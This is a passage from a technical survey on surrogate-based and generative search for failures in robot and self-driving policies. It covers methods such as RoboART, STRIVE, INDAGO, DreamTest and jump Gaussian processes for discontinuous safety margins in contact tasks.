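Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model in a similar way, but without a surrogate or gradients from the simulator. The model generates sequences of disturbances, such as sensor errors over 200 time steps, and takes the desired safety margin as an extra input. The method works as follows:

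1. Draw 10,000 sequences from the assumed distribution of disturbances, run them and train the model on the results.
2. Set a threshold at the margin that separates the worst 30% or 50% of the sequences from the rest.
3. Ask the model for sequences with margins between this threshold and failure, and run another 10,000.
4. Lower the threshold, retrain on all sequences below the previous one, and return to step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

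The two hardest tests were a simulated lunar lander with 400 disturbance values and an F-16 autopilot with 1,200. Each search used 100,000 simulations. In random sampling, the lander failed about once in 1.8 million runs and the F-16 about once in 9,000. After training, 67% of the generated sequences made the lander fail and 69% made the F-16 fail.

Delecki and colleagues also measured *coverage*, the share of 1,000 reference failures, found by random sampling, that had a generated sequence nearby. The diffusion method's coverage was 88% for the lander and 98% for the F-16. On the lander, a reinforcement-learning search produced failures in 91% of its samples but covered only 3% of the reference failures, because it kept repeating similar ones. The diffusion method suits fast simulators, because at one minute per rollout, 100,000 simulations would take 69 days.

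### Editing photographs of a real robot's workspace

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applies a diffusion model to robot manipulation without simulating the robot. Its method, RoboART, edits photographs from the start of normal episodes according to written instructions, such as "add a person close to the table". The researchers chose twelve changes by hand: three colours of light, three table backgrounds, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. RoboART samples edited images for each change but has no search loop. The researchers suggest adding one that explores changes similar to those with poor predicted results.

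To predict success, RoboART uses the policy's internal representation of each image. It measures how far an edited image lies from the most similar normal images, and flags the edited image if the distance exceeds a threshold. Both policies tested succeed in about 65% of normal episodes, so RoboART sets the threshold to flag about 35% of normal images. The predicted success rate for a change is the share of edited images that stay below the threshold. If 90 of 100 images with a new table height exceed the threshold, the prediction is 10%. This estimate depends only on the first moment of an episode, while a world model would predict how the rest unfolds.

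Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions with more than 500 trials on a real arm, at least 20 for each policy under each change. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With 20 trials per change, chance alone would produce an average error of up to 9 points, so the first result is close to the best such a test can show. The predicted order of the changes was mostly right, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. For the first policy, RoboART correctly predicted that a new table height would degrade performance far more than a person nearby.

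The predictions also helped with retraining. The researchers collected about 100 new demonstrations under each of the three changes where the first policy was predicted to do worst. After retraining, its success rate under those changes was two to seven times as high. Its success rate also improved two- to fivefold under other lighting and background colours, for which they had collected no new data.

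### Failures missing from the training data

A generator reproduces the patterns in its training data, which often contains few or no failures. If the glass stands upright in every training scene, a search over latent codes is unlikely to find that the arm fails when the glass lies on its side.

Rempe and colleagues' traffic data contained no collisions, so a strong penalty on improbable codes made it difficult for vehicles to hit the planner's car. They therefore reduced the penalty for the vehicle closest to a collision. In the example with vehicles at 2 m and 5 m, the nearer one keeps only 5% of its penalty. The same reduction applies to the term that keeps codes close to the original scene. As a result, the learned model puts the weakest constraint on the vehicle that causes the crash, so that vehicle's behaviour most needs a separate check.

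WOGAN has a similar problem because its first training data come from random tests. In 50 repetitions, its generators never produced a test that exceeded the transmission's speed limit of 120, although four of seven conventional tools in a 2023 competition did so in every attempt. This is probably because random throttle signals rarely bring the speed close to that limit, which leaves the GAN with few useful examples. Peltomäki and Porres reserve about a quarter of the training budget for random tests so that the generator can escape a poor region. A tester with a pretrained scene model could similarly use part of the budget to test raw parameters.

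### When nearby codes give different scenes

A Gaussian process over codes assumes that nearby codes have similar margins, which requires them to decode to similar scenes. Suppose that in every training scene the glass is on the left or right of the table, never in the middle. Because the decoder is continuous, the glass has to cross the middle on any path from a left-hand code to a right-hand one. If it crosses within a very short stretch of the path, neighbouring codes give very different scenes. If it crosses over a long stretch, many codes decode to tables unlike any in the training data.

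The opposite problem occurs when the code has more numbers than the scenario. Peltomäki and Porres always used codes of ten numbers, even for the aircraft test, which has three parameters. Many distant codes must then decode to the same scenario, and a surrogate over codes would have to learn that scenario's margin separately for each code. Their surrogate avoids this by taking the decoded scenario as input, but its input is then longer than the code whenever the scenario has more numbers.

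A tester can check for both problems without rollouts by decoding pairs of codes and comparing distances between codes with distances between scenes. But the margin can change abruptly even in a well-behaved latent space. Peltomäki and colleagues show two roads that look almost alike. On one, at most 26% of the car left its lane, and on the other 99% did, which gives margins of +0.69 and −0.04 against the 95% limit.

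### Realism and reproduction

The right way to check a failure depends on what the decoder produces. If it produces simulator settings, running the policy in the simulator confirms the failure, although the scenario may still be implausible. If it produces camera images, the policy may fail because of a flaw in the image that no real camera would record. For example, RoboART's edits change the colour of the light without moving the shadows. They also alter the overhead and wrist views separately, so a new object can have a different shape in each.

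| Method | How it searches | Realism check | Where researchers observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | gradients through a stand-in for the planner | comparison with recorded driving; search for an escape path | simulated traffic |
| WOGAN | sampling, filtered by a surrogate | validity rules for roads | simulators |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | repeated sampling and retraining | comparison with failures from random sampling | simulators |
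| RoboART | sampling of edited images | vision-language model that rejects bad edits | real robot arm |

Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE's colliding vehicles with those from a search that used the same model of vehicle motion but no learned traffic model. Both searches ran against a planner that replayed a recorded drive. STRIVE's vehicles accelerated less (0.98 m/s² compared with 2.00 m/s²), stayed closer to recorded trajectories (0.72 m compared with 0.97 m), and hit non-drivable areas in fewer scenarios (10.8% compared with 16.5%). They were also more probable under the traffic model, but this is weak evidence of realism because STRIVE optimizes that probability.

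A realistic collision may still be unavoidable, for example if several vehicles box the car in. Rempe and colleagues therefore kept the other vehicles on their paths and searched for a safe path for the planner's car. They found one in 86.8% of the rule-based planner's collisions and discarded the rest. The remaining scenarios exposed a defect in the planner, which couldn't change lanes. As a result, in most head-on and rear-end collisions, no setting of its parameters prevented the crash.

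Before making predictions, RoboART generates four versions of every edited image, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects all four. Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether flawed images explained the prediction errors by giving the detector real photographs taken under the same changes. The average errors were 20 and 21 percentage points, no better than with edited images. But they had only about 20 photographs per change, versus 100 edited images, so the comparison can't rule out a modest effect from the editing.

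The robot trials reproduced the types of change, such as blue light or a higher table, rather than individual edited images. Reproducing the types is enough to predict an average success rate. To confirm a particular failure from a search over codes, the tester would have to rebuild the decoded scene on a real table and run the policy there. This kind of search cannot find failures whose causes are invisible to the camera. For example, a cup that is heavier than it looks produces the same image as a light one, so finding a failure caused by the extra weight requires a physical trial or a simulator that models mass.

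## Neural networks and world models as surrogates

Some of the searches above use a neural network instead of a Gaussian process. WOGAN's network predicts how far a car will leave its lane, and Anwar and colleagues' network predicts how well a robot will do at a task. A network is attractive when the tester has thousands of past rollouts, many scenario parameters or only pass/fail labels.

### When a network is the better choice

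Inverting the matrix K for 10,000 rollouts takes about 37,000 times as long as for 300, but the time to train a network grows roughly in proportion to the number of rollouts. A network can also learn which combinations of parameters matter, such as the cup's position relative to the glass, while a standard kernel depends only on how far apart two scenarios are. But with 30 rollouts, a Gaussian process is usually the safer choice, because a network with thousands of weights can fit 30 margins in many different ways.

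The standard Gaussian process formulas assume that each rollout returns a number with normally distributed noise. Pass/fail labels break that assumption, and the predictions then need approximations. A neural *classifier* handles labels directly. It outputs a chance of failure p(x), and training minimizes

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))]

where yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The weights wᵢ are there because failures are rare. If 100 of 5,000 rollouts failed, a network that always predicts a pass is right 98% of the time and useless. A common remedy gives each rollout the weight n/(2n_c), where n_c is the number of rollouts with the same label. Each failure then has a weight of 25 and each pass a weight of 0.51. As a side effect, a scenario with a true failure chance of 2% gets a prediction of about 50%, so the output is good for ranking scenarios but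 isn't a probability.

### Uncertainty from disagreement

A single network gives no measure of its own uncertainty. A *deep ensemble* estimates uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Suppose five networks predict margins of 2.8, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 and 3.2 cm for one scenario, and 4.0, 1.0, −0.5, 2.5 and 3.0 cm for another. The means and standard deviations are 3.0 ± 0.14 cm and 2.0 ± 1.6 cm, and any of the earlier acquisition functions can use them. Dropout, which Anwar and colleagues use, produces varied predictions by randomly switching off units in one network, so only that network has to be trained.

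Gaussian processes and neural network ensembles can both fail far from any rollout in the training data. There, a Gaussian process's standard deviation returns to its prior value. Networks trained on the same rollouts may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement can then be mistaken for reliability.

### Three model types in one search

Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, build their ensemble from different kinds of model. Their method, SAMOTA, combines Kriging, a polynomial and a radial basis function network, which adds up bell-shaped bumps centred on chosen points. Model i has the weight

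wᵢ = (E − eᵢ) / ((k − 1) E)

where eᵢ is its training error, E is the sum of the errors and k is the number of models. The uncertainty is the largest difference between any two predictions. If the models predict margins of 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5 cm and have errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The combined prediction is 1.2 cm, with an uncertainty of 2.5 cm.

SAMOTA searches for violations of several requirements at once:

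1. Simulate a small, well-spread set of scenarios.
2. For each requirement not yet violated, fit an ensemble to all results so far. Use it to run an evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best scenarios.
3. Simulate the scenario with the worst predicted outcome and the one with the most uncertain prediction.
4. Group the worst 20% of simulated scenarios into clusters, fit a small surrogate to each cluster, search it in the same way and simulate the best candidate.
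5. Return to step 2 until time runs out.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested a self-driving system, Pylot, in the detailed driving simulator CARLA, where each run takes 5 to 10 minutes. Each search looked for violations of six requirements, including staying in lane and avoiding pedestrians, and ran for two hours, repeated 20 times. SAMOTA found violations of a larger share of the requirements than random search did. A randomly chosen SAMOTA search beats a randomly chosen random search about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. Two evolutionary searches without surrogates weren't significantly better than random search, because they completed only about five generations. SAMOTA completed more than 800, nearly all of them on its surrogates.

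These results count violated requirements, so they don't show how many failures each method found. They suggest that the training data matters more than the type of model. In the local search, Kriging, polynomials and radial basis functions performed about equally well, but fitting a separate model to each cluster clearly worked better than fitting one model to all the worst scenarios together. Starting with a large database of earlier simulations helped only during the first hour. A similar database in the same study held 587 scenarios, or at least 49 hours of simulation.

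### Learning from a policy's own training

A policy trained by reinforcement learning practises in thousands of scenarios and fails in many of them, so its training log is a free set of labelled rollouts. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, use it in a tool called INDAGO. They discard the earliest episodes, in which the policy fails almost everywhere, and train a small classifier on the rest. The search then works as follows:

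1. Start from a scenario in which the policy failed during training.
2. Compute how much a small change in each parameter would raise the predicted chance of failure.
3. Change the parameter with the largest effect, in the direction that raises the prediction, and keep the result if the scenario is valid.
4. Repeat for 5 to 30 seconds, then run the finished policy in the best scenario found.

This version is a hill climber. A second version evolves a population of scenarios with a genetic algorithm.

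The tests use three systems. In *parking*, a car must reach a free slot without hitting parked vehicles, and 24 numbers describe the target slot, the car's starting pose and which of 20 slots are occupied. In *humanoid*, a simulated two-legged robot must stay upright for 300 time steps from a slightly disturbed posture, described by 47 joint positions and velocities. In *driving*, a car steers by camera along a track with 12 elements, each described by two numbers.

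The classifiers were poor by ordinary standards. On parking, only 24% of the episodes the classifier flagged were failures, and it flagged 17% of all failures. But to guide a search, a classifier only needs to identify which changes make failure more likely. The table shows the average number of failures in 100 scenarios chosen by each method.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
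| Random sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest-scoring of many random scenarios | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climber | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found more failures, but the hill climber's were more varied. Further training taught each policy to handle the failing scenarios, so none of those scenarios was impossible.

Rerunning the logged failures is a surprisingly strong baseline. It produced 31 failures on parking, more than either version of INDAGO, and 13 on driving. Since INDAGO starts from logged failures, some of the failures it finds may also be repeats.

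When the log contains very few failures, it helps to predict how close an episode came to failing, rather than only whether it failed. Biagiola and Tonella trained new policies under easier conditions, which left 17 usable failures on parking and 13 on driving. They then replaced the classifier with a network that predicts closeness to failure, measured, for example, by the car's largest distance from the centre of the track. Per 100 scenarios, this network led to 10 failures on driving and 12 on humanoid, while the classifier led to 3 on each. On parking, both led to 3.

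INDAGO's score does not reward variety. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) keep INDAGO's classifier but add a second objective, the distance from scenarios already chosen. Counting failures with similar trajectories as one, they report up to 83% more unique failures than INDAGO on driving and up to 40% more on parking.

### Imagining the whole episode

INDAGO's classifier uses one label per episode and ignores everything that happened before the end. DreamTest, from Xu and colleagues, learns from every step in the log. Its surrogate is a *world model*, a network that predicts what happens next given the current state and action. To score a scenario x, it proceeds as follows:

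1. Convert x into a starting state.
2. Predict the policy's next action, using an imitation of the policy learned from the log.
3. Predict the next state, the probability d that the episode ends there, and the probability y that such an ending would be a failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.
5. Imagine N episodes in this way and average their scores.

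Neither the simulator nor the real policy runs during these steps. The episodes differ because each predicted state includes a random component. The score is

score(x) = (1/N) Σₙ Σₜ qₙₜ yₙₜ, with qₙₜ = dₙₜ × (1 − dₙ₁) × … × (1 − dₙ,ₜ₋₁)

where qₙₜ is the probability that imagined episode n ends at step t. Suppose an imagined episode has a 10% chance of ending at step 1 and, if it continues, a 50% chance of ending at step 2. The weights of these steps are 0.10 and 0.45, and the last step, step 3, receives the remaining 0.45. If the failure predictions are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the episode's score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.18 = 0.605. The weights matter because training teaches the model to predict failure only at the end of an episode. When Xu and colleagues used a plain average over steps instead, rankings became significantly worse on all three test systems.

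They used the same three systems as INDAGO. The fresh labels in the table come from rerunning about 90% of the logged scenarios with the finished policy.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario parameters | 24 | 47 | 24 |
| Logged episodes | 5,099 | 12,000 | 5,779 |
| Failure rate, logged labels | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate, fresh labels | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Labels that changed | 2.0% | 7.9% | 10.0% |

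Xu and colleagues judged the rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of true failures among the top-ranked scenarios, averaged over different cut-off points. A random ranking scores the base failure rate. With fresh labels, DreamTest scored 0.120 on parking (against 0.061 for the best rival surrogate), 0.198 on humanoid (against 0.177) and 0.422 on driving (against 0.304). The difference on humanoid wasn't significant. DreamTest also led on five sets of scenarios outside the training range, such as cars starting farther from the parking slots.

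Imagining the episode helps most when the outcome depends on a long interaction. Without imagined episodes, a simple classifier applied to the same model's internal description of the scenario scored 0.177 on driving instead of 0.393 (with logged labels). On the humanoid task the score hardly changed, probably because the robot's starting posture largely determines whether it falls. The imagined episodes aren't very accurate. On driving, for example, an imagined car may continue past the point where the real one crashes. This lowers the score, but the scenarios only have to be ranked in roughly the right order.

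### Failures found with 50 rollouts

In the main comparison, each method proposed 50 scenarios, and the simulator ran each once. Xu and colleagues combined every surrogate with up to three searches: ranking 3,000 random candidates, the genetic algorithm and the hill climber. They counted only *novel* failures, meaning those that did not repeat a logged one, and averaged over ten repetitions.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
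|---|---|---|---|
| Ten DreamTest models, best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best rival ensemble, best search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| One DreamTest model, best search | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Ten Kriging models, ranking | 1.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| One Kriging model, ranking | 1.2 | 8.4 | 5.5 |

DreamTest's lead over the best competing method is significant on parking (p = 0.019) and driving (p = 0.005), but not on humanoid (p = 0.10). Random sampling found 0.5 failures on parking, close to the 0.7 expected from a 1.4% failure rate. Xu and colleagues ran Bartlett and colleagues' method only on parking, where it found 5.7 failures.

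Averaging ten models made a large difference for DreamTest but very little for Kriging. A likely reason is that networks trained from different random starts make different errors, which partly cancel, whereas Kriging models fitted to similar data give similar predictions.

In the driving experiment, 12.8% of the logged roads fail when rerun, so 50 random roads from the same distribution should contain about six failures. Random sampling found fewer than one, and the gap is unexplained. The logged roads may be harder than those the generator produces for testing, so DreamTest's 12.2 failures are difficult to compare with the base failure rate.

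DreamTest did best with the hill climber on parking and with ranking on driving. The genetic algorithm worked badly with DreamTest on driving because 33.0 of the 36.8 failures it produced per run were exact repeats of logged failures. Xu and colleagues suggest that an accurate model keeps the search close to the failing road it started from, while a less accurate one lets it move to new roads. With the genetic algorithm on parking, INDAGO's classifier found slightly more novel failures than DreamTest (11.2 versus 10.1).

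To measure variety, Xu and colleagues grouped the failures by behaviour, using every number of groups from 2 to 40, and counted how many groups each method reached. With ranking, DreamTest reached the most groups at every setting except driving with a small number of groups, where several rivals reached more. The genetic algorithm again did poorly on driving, reaching an average of 1.1 groups per run compared with 4.8 for ranking.

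Training takes longer than the validation rollouts. One DreamTest model trains in about 20 minutes on parking and an hour on driving, so training ten models one after another takes 3.3 and 10 hours. If a rollout takes one minute, random sampling on parking could run 200 rollouts in those 3.3 hours and find about two failures, far fewer than DreamTest's 14.5. On driving, 10 hours would allow 600 rollouts. The best search without a surrogate found 0.7 failures per 50 rollouts, which would give about eight in 600, so DreamTest's advantage there is much smaller on first use. The advantage grows if the tester reuses the models for several searches of the same policy.

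### Logged labels go stale

A training log records how earlier versions of the policy behaved. Up to 10% of labels changed when the scenarios were rerun, and the share was much higher among failures, which a failure search depends on most. On parking, 60% of the roughly 118 logged failures became passes, as did about 59% on humanoid and 38% on driving. Many passes also became failures, including 291 on driving. Not all of these changes are due to learning, because the policy also tries random actions during training, and the humanoid and driving simulators can return different results for the same scenario.

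A tester with such a log should therefore start by rerunning the failures it records. On parking, this takes about two hours at one minute per rollout and confirms roughly 47 failures that still occur, more per rollout than any of the searches found. None of these failures are new, but they show which weaknesses remain after training and give the surrogate correct labels for the scenarios that matter most.

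Many robot policies have no log of this kind. A policy trained only to imitate human demonstrations doesn't act during training, so there are no failures of its own to record. The tester then has to run simulations to get every label, as Kanwal and colleagues do for the random forest in their search.

### Why the Kriging result is no test of Bayesian optimization

The Kriging models found only 1.3 failures on parking, but they weren't part of a Bayesian optimization loop. Xu and colleagues fitted each model once, to a sample of 2,000 or 3,000 logged episodes, and used it to choose all 50 scenarios without feedback from the simulator. They ranked scenarios only by the predicted chance of failure, without an acquisition function that accounts for uncertainty. The log also contained stale pass/fail labels instead of safety margins, so the data didn't show which passing episodes came closer to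 failure.

Feedback matters most when the surrogate is wrong. If it wrongly predicts failures for one group of parking slots, most of the 50 rollouts in a fixed list may go to those slots. A search that refits the surrogate after every rollout would switch to other slots after the first few cars parked safely. Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, classified 14 papers on surrogate-based testing and found none that built a surrogate automatically from data and then left it unchanged.

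DreamTest also worked from a fixed log, so the comparison does show that its model extracts more from such a log than Kriging does. A test of Bayesian optimization would fit the Gaussian process to safety margins, use it to choose the 50 rollouts one at a time, and refit it after each result. DreamTest could also retrain on new rollouts, but not after every one, because each model takes 20 minutes or more to train.

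## Safety margins that jump when contact is made or lost

A Gaussian process fitted to safety margins assumes that a small change in the scenario causes a small change in the margin. Contact often breaks this assumption. Suppose a gripper tries to lift a 300 g cup, which weighs 2.94 N, by squeezing it between two fingers that each press with 5 N. Friction can carry at most 10 N times the friction coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.30, friction can carry 3.00 N and the cup rises, but with 0.29 it can carry only 2.90 N, so the fingers slide up the cup's sides and the cup stays on the table.

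If the requirement is a lift of 10 cm and the arm rises by 15 cm, the margin is +5 cm for every friction coefficient above 0.294 and −10 cm for every coefficient below it. A plot of the margin against friction has two flat *plateaus* joined by a *cliff*. *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a slight upward force does not move a cube resting on the floor.

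Small differences in geometry can also make the safety margin jump. If a finger that would just clear the cup's rim arrives a millimetre lower, it may knock the cup over instead of closing around it. In an insertion task in *ConCent* (2026), a wrong contact turned the block in the robot's grip, and the block jammed against the rim of the hole. *Unscented Bayesian Optimization for Safe Robot Grasping* (Nogueira, Martinez-Cantin and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual measures of grasp quality as noisy and discontinuous.

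### A cliff sampled at five points

In this example, the margin is +1 for x below 0.6 and −1 above it. The tester runs x = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives three passes and two failures. The table shows what a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1 predicts from these results.

| x | True margin | Length scale 0.2 | Length scale 0.05 |
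|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +1 | 1.23 ± 0.09 | 0.27 ± 0.98 |
| 0.55 | +1 | 0.60 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.80 |
| 0.8 | −1 | −1.38 ± 0.12 | −0.27 ± 0.98 |
| 1.0 | −1 | −0.40 ± 0.35 | −0.14 ± 0.99 |

With the longer length scale, the curve has to drop steeply between 0.5 and 0.7, and it overshoots on both sides. At x = 0.8 it predicts −1.38, more than three standard deviations below the true margin. Expected improvement peaks very close to this point, with a value of 0.38, because the model predicts a worse failure than the two already found, but the rollout returns −1 again.

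The model also understates the uncertainty in the cliff's location. If the cliff were at 0.52 instead of 0.6, the five results and the model's predictions would be the same. The point x = 0.55 would then be a certain failure, but the model would still predict a margin there almost ten standard deviations above zero.

With the shorter length scale, the model learns almost nothing between rollouts. Expected improvement then selects a point about 0.05 from a known failure, where the outcome is again −1. The next rollout repeats a failure with either length scale.

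The likelihood of the five margins is only 1.3 times as high for the longer length scale, so the data barely distinguish the two. The difference becomes clear once the search has sampled close to the cliff on both sides. If it has run x = 0.59 and x = 0.61, a difference of 2 between their margins is a 20-standard-deviation event with a length scale of 0.2 but a 1.5-standard-deviation event with 0.01, so fitting favours very short length scales. As with the kinks in combined requirements, the model then learns little about the smooth parts, which here are the plateaus.

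The same problem appears when engineers tune controllers. *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems* (2022) describes a performance measure that can jump at the border between stable and unstable behaviour. In its example, the Gaussian process overestimated the cost near the border, so the acquisition function was small at the true optimum and the search was unlikely to sample there.

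### A failure pocket inside a plateau

Now suppose the margin is +1 everywhere except between x = 0.42 and x = 0.45, where it is −1. All five rollouts return +1, and so would a rollout at 0.41, only 0.01 from the failure region. The surrogate has no slope pointing toward the failures, and replacing it with a classifier or another model doesn't help, because the data contain no sign of them.

The best strategy here is to spread the rollouts out. Random sampling needs 99 rollouts for a 95% chance of hitting a pocket that covers 3% of one parameter's range, while 34 evenly spaced rollouts are certain to hit it. An acquisition function that favours uncertain scenarios spaces its rollouts similarly. This works only with few parameters, because a grid that fine would have more than a million points in four dimensions.

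### Surrogates that allow jumps

The easiest change is to use a rougher kernel, although the surrogate will still fit a continuous curve across the jump. *Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions* (2023) found signs that the Matérn-3/2 kernel, which requires only one derivative, is the most accurate choice for piecewise-constant functions.

*Classification surrogates* predict only whether a scenario passes. In the five-point example, a classifier places the border between 0.5 and 0.7. Each rollout at the midpoint halves that interval, so four rollouts narrow it to 0.0125. With several parameters the border is a surface, and the search has to repeat this narrowing all along it. A classifier also doesn't use the margin by which each rollout passed.

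*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) uses a hybrid model. A successful rollout contributes its measured value, while a failure contributes only the constraint that the hidden value is on the wrong side of a threshold. The model therefore doesn't have to fit a large artificial penalty for failures, and it estimates the threshold from the data. As with plain pass/fail labels, its predictions must be computed approximately.

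*Decision trees* represent jumps directly. A tree fitted to the five points could split at 0.6 and predict +1 on one side and −1 on the other. But each split usually uses only one parameter. In the cup example, the critical friction coefficient rises with the cup's weight, so the cliff runs diagonally across a plot of weight against friction, and the tree has to approximate it with a staircase. A single tree also predicts only one value in each region, and a tester needs a forest or some other addition to get a useful estimate of uncertainty.

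*Partitioned models* fit a separate Gaussian process to each region. Part-X, a method covered with failure counting, works with boxes. Other partitions use trees or the cells around chosen centre points. Park (2021), in *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions*, objects that such partitions handle curved borders badly, since they produce many small regions with only a few data points each. His *jump Gaussian process* divides the data afresh for every prediction:

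1. Take the rollouts nearest to the scenario x.
2. Draw a straight border through this neighbourhood and treat the margins on its two sides as independent.
3. Choose the border and the kernel settings that make the nearby margins most likely.
4. Predict the margin at x from the rollouts on its own side only.
5. Fit an ordinary model to the whole neighbourhood as well, and keep whichever of the two explains the data better.

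At x = 0.8 in the example, this could predict −1 from the rollouts at 0.7 and 0.9 without the passing rollouts affecting the prediction. At x = 0.55 it has to choose a border that the data don't determine. The border also has one more coefficient than the scenario has parameters, 37 for the full tabletop scene, and the method must estimate them from nearby rollouts alone. Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025) report in *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* that fitting everything jointly is difficult. They fit the neighbourhood size separately and add an input that records whether outputs in the area are high or low. Each change improved predictions considerably on their benchmarks.

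*Learned kernels* transform the scenario before passing it to the Gaussian process. *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression* (Calandra, Peters and colleagues, 2014) trains a small neural network together with the kernel, so that the network can move the two sides of a cliff far apart. On a step from 0 to 1 with 100 training points, the typical prediction error was 0.02, compared with 0.58 for a squared-exponential kernel. Much of that gap probably comes from extrapolation rather than the cliff, because the test points ran from −5 to 5 while nearly all the training points were between −2.5 and 2.5. An ordinary model that fell back to its prior mean of 0 beyond 2.5 would have an error of 0.5 from that stretch alone. Calandra and colleagues also found that their model could put the jump in slightly the wrong place when data near the step were sparse, and they warn that training the network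 and kernel together can end in a poor local optimum.

*Input warping* is a more restricted transformation that stretches one parameter's scale where the margin changes quickly. For example, a warp could spread the interval from 0.5 to 0.7 over 80% of the new scale. With a length scale of 0.2, the correlation between 0.5 and 0.7 then falls from 0.61 to 0.0003, while the correlation between 0.1 and 0.5 rises from 0.14 to 0.88. The model can then fit the jump at the cliff and still use distant rollouts on the plateau. Warping each parameter separately can't follow the diagonal cliff in the cup example, but *deep Gaussian processes* can, because their first layer learns to stretch all the inputs together. *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes* (2023) uses two layers of Gaussian processes to locate the border of a failure region. The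 hidden layer has no closed-form solution, so the method averages over many possible versions of it, which takes much more computation than fitting an ordinary Gaussian process.

### Redesigning the margin

A tester can often remove the jump by measuring a different quantity. In the cup example, the friction reserve, 10 N times the coefficient minus 2.94 N, has the same sign as the lift margin. It falls from 1.06 N at a coefficient of 0.40 to 0.06 N at 0.30 and −0.04 N at 0.29. An ordinary Gaussian process can fit this straight line from two or three rollouts and predict where it crosses zero. *Scaffolded Learning of In-place Trotting Gait for a Quadruped Robot* (2021) uses a force in a similar way. A strain gauge measures how much of a suspended robot's weight its own legs carry, so the score is a percentage instead of a pass or fail for standing.

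Another option is to measure partial progress. In the insertion test of *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning* (2026), at least 5.25 cm of a peg must enter a hole. Subtracting 5.25 cm from the final depth gives a margin that distinguishes a peg jammed at 5 cm from one jammed at 1 cm. But a peg that misses the hole rests on the surface at depth zero, so the margin is the same whether it missed by 1 mm or 20 mm. The tester can remove this plateau by also subtracting the peg's sideways distance to the hole when the depth is zero.

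Results from *IndustReal* (2023) suggest how much information a yes/no score can lose. Its policy fully inserted pegs in 88.6% of attempts and got them at least partly into the hole in 96.6%, so about 70% of the failed attempts got the peg partly in.

Grading only the failures does not remove the jump in cost between falling and staying upright. *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots* (2018) assigns a fall a cost of 100 minus the distance covered, and a successful walk a cost equal to its speed error. A robot that falls after 20 units of distance has a cost of 80, while one that stays upright with a speed error of 0.5 has a cost of 0.5. This cost ranks the falls by severity, but the speed error may be a poor measure of how close a successful walk came to a fall.

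A new margin must still be negative exactly when the robot violates the requirement, or the search will optimize the wrong quantity. Margins based on force have the further weakness that they depend on how well the simulator models contact. *ConCent* trained an insertion policy with a reward based on contact events, after matching the simulated contact geometry to a demonstration. The complete method succeeded in 80% of real attempts, but without the matching step, the reward had no clear advantage over a hand-designed geometric one.

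### Evidence from contact tasks

Most tests of jump-tolerant surrogates use artificial functions or data from other fields. Park tested his model on simulated functions. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) uses functions of two to four parameters, each made of two smooth surfaces separated by a plane, and shows that an ordinary Gaussian process smooths across the jump. *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces* (2018) combines a classifier with a surface model for simulated heart cells. Calandra and colleagues, however, used data from a walking biped robot. They predicted its left knee angle from its other joints and its foot contacts, and the learned kernel reduced the error only from 0.20 to 0.19.

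There are few direct tests on contact tasks, and most look for good behaviour instead of failures. Nogueira and colleagues used Bayesian optimization to place a simulated robot hand on a bottle, a mug, a glass and a drill, with 40 random grasps followed by 60 chosen by the optimizer. The mug was hard because the hand approached the side with the handle, where few positions give a good grasp. They report that this made the Gaussian process less accurate. A failure search has the same difficulty when few positions fail. *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior* (2018) reports that Bayesian optimization with squared-exponential kernels did worse than random choice on a grasp and placement planning task. The paper attributes this to unsuitable kernels, partly because the parameters included angles, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of jumps in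 the objective. Marco and colleagues used their hybrid model to tune a real four-legged robot, which learned to jump significantly higher than with manual tuning.

Studies that do search for contact failures mostly work without a Gaussian process. The largest body of evidence here comes from *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, which tests grasping, inserting a USB plug and opening drawers. Its search runs as follows:

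1. Create ten deformed versions of an object by moving its handles, the surface points mentioned earlier.
2. Test the policy on each version in many randomized trials: 64 for grasping, 128 for insertion and 4,096 for drawers.
3. Keep the shapes with the worst average results, copy them to form a new group of ten, and change a random half of the handles in each.
4. Repeat for ten rounds.

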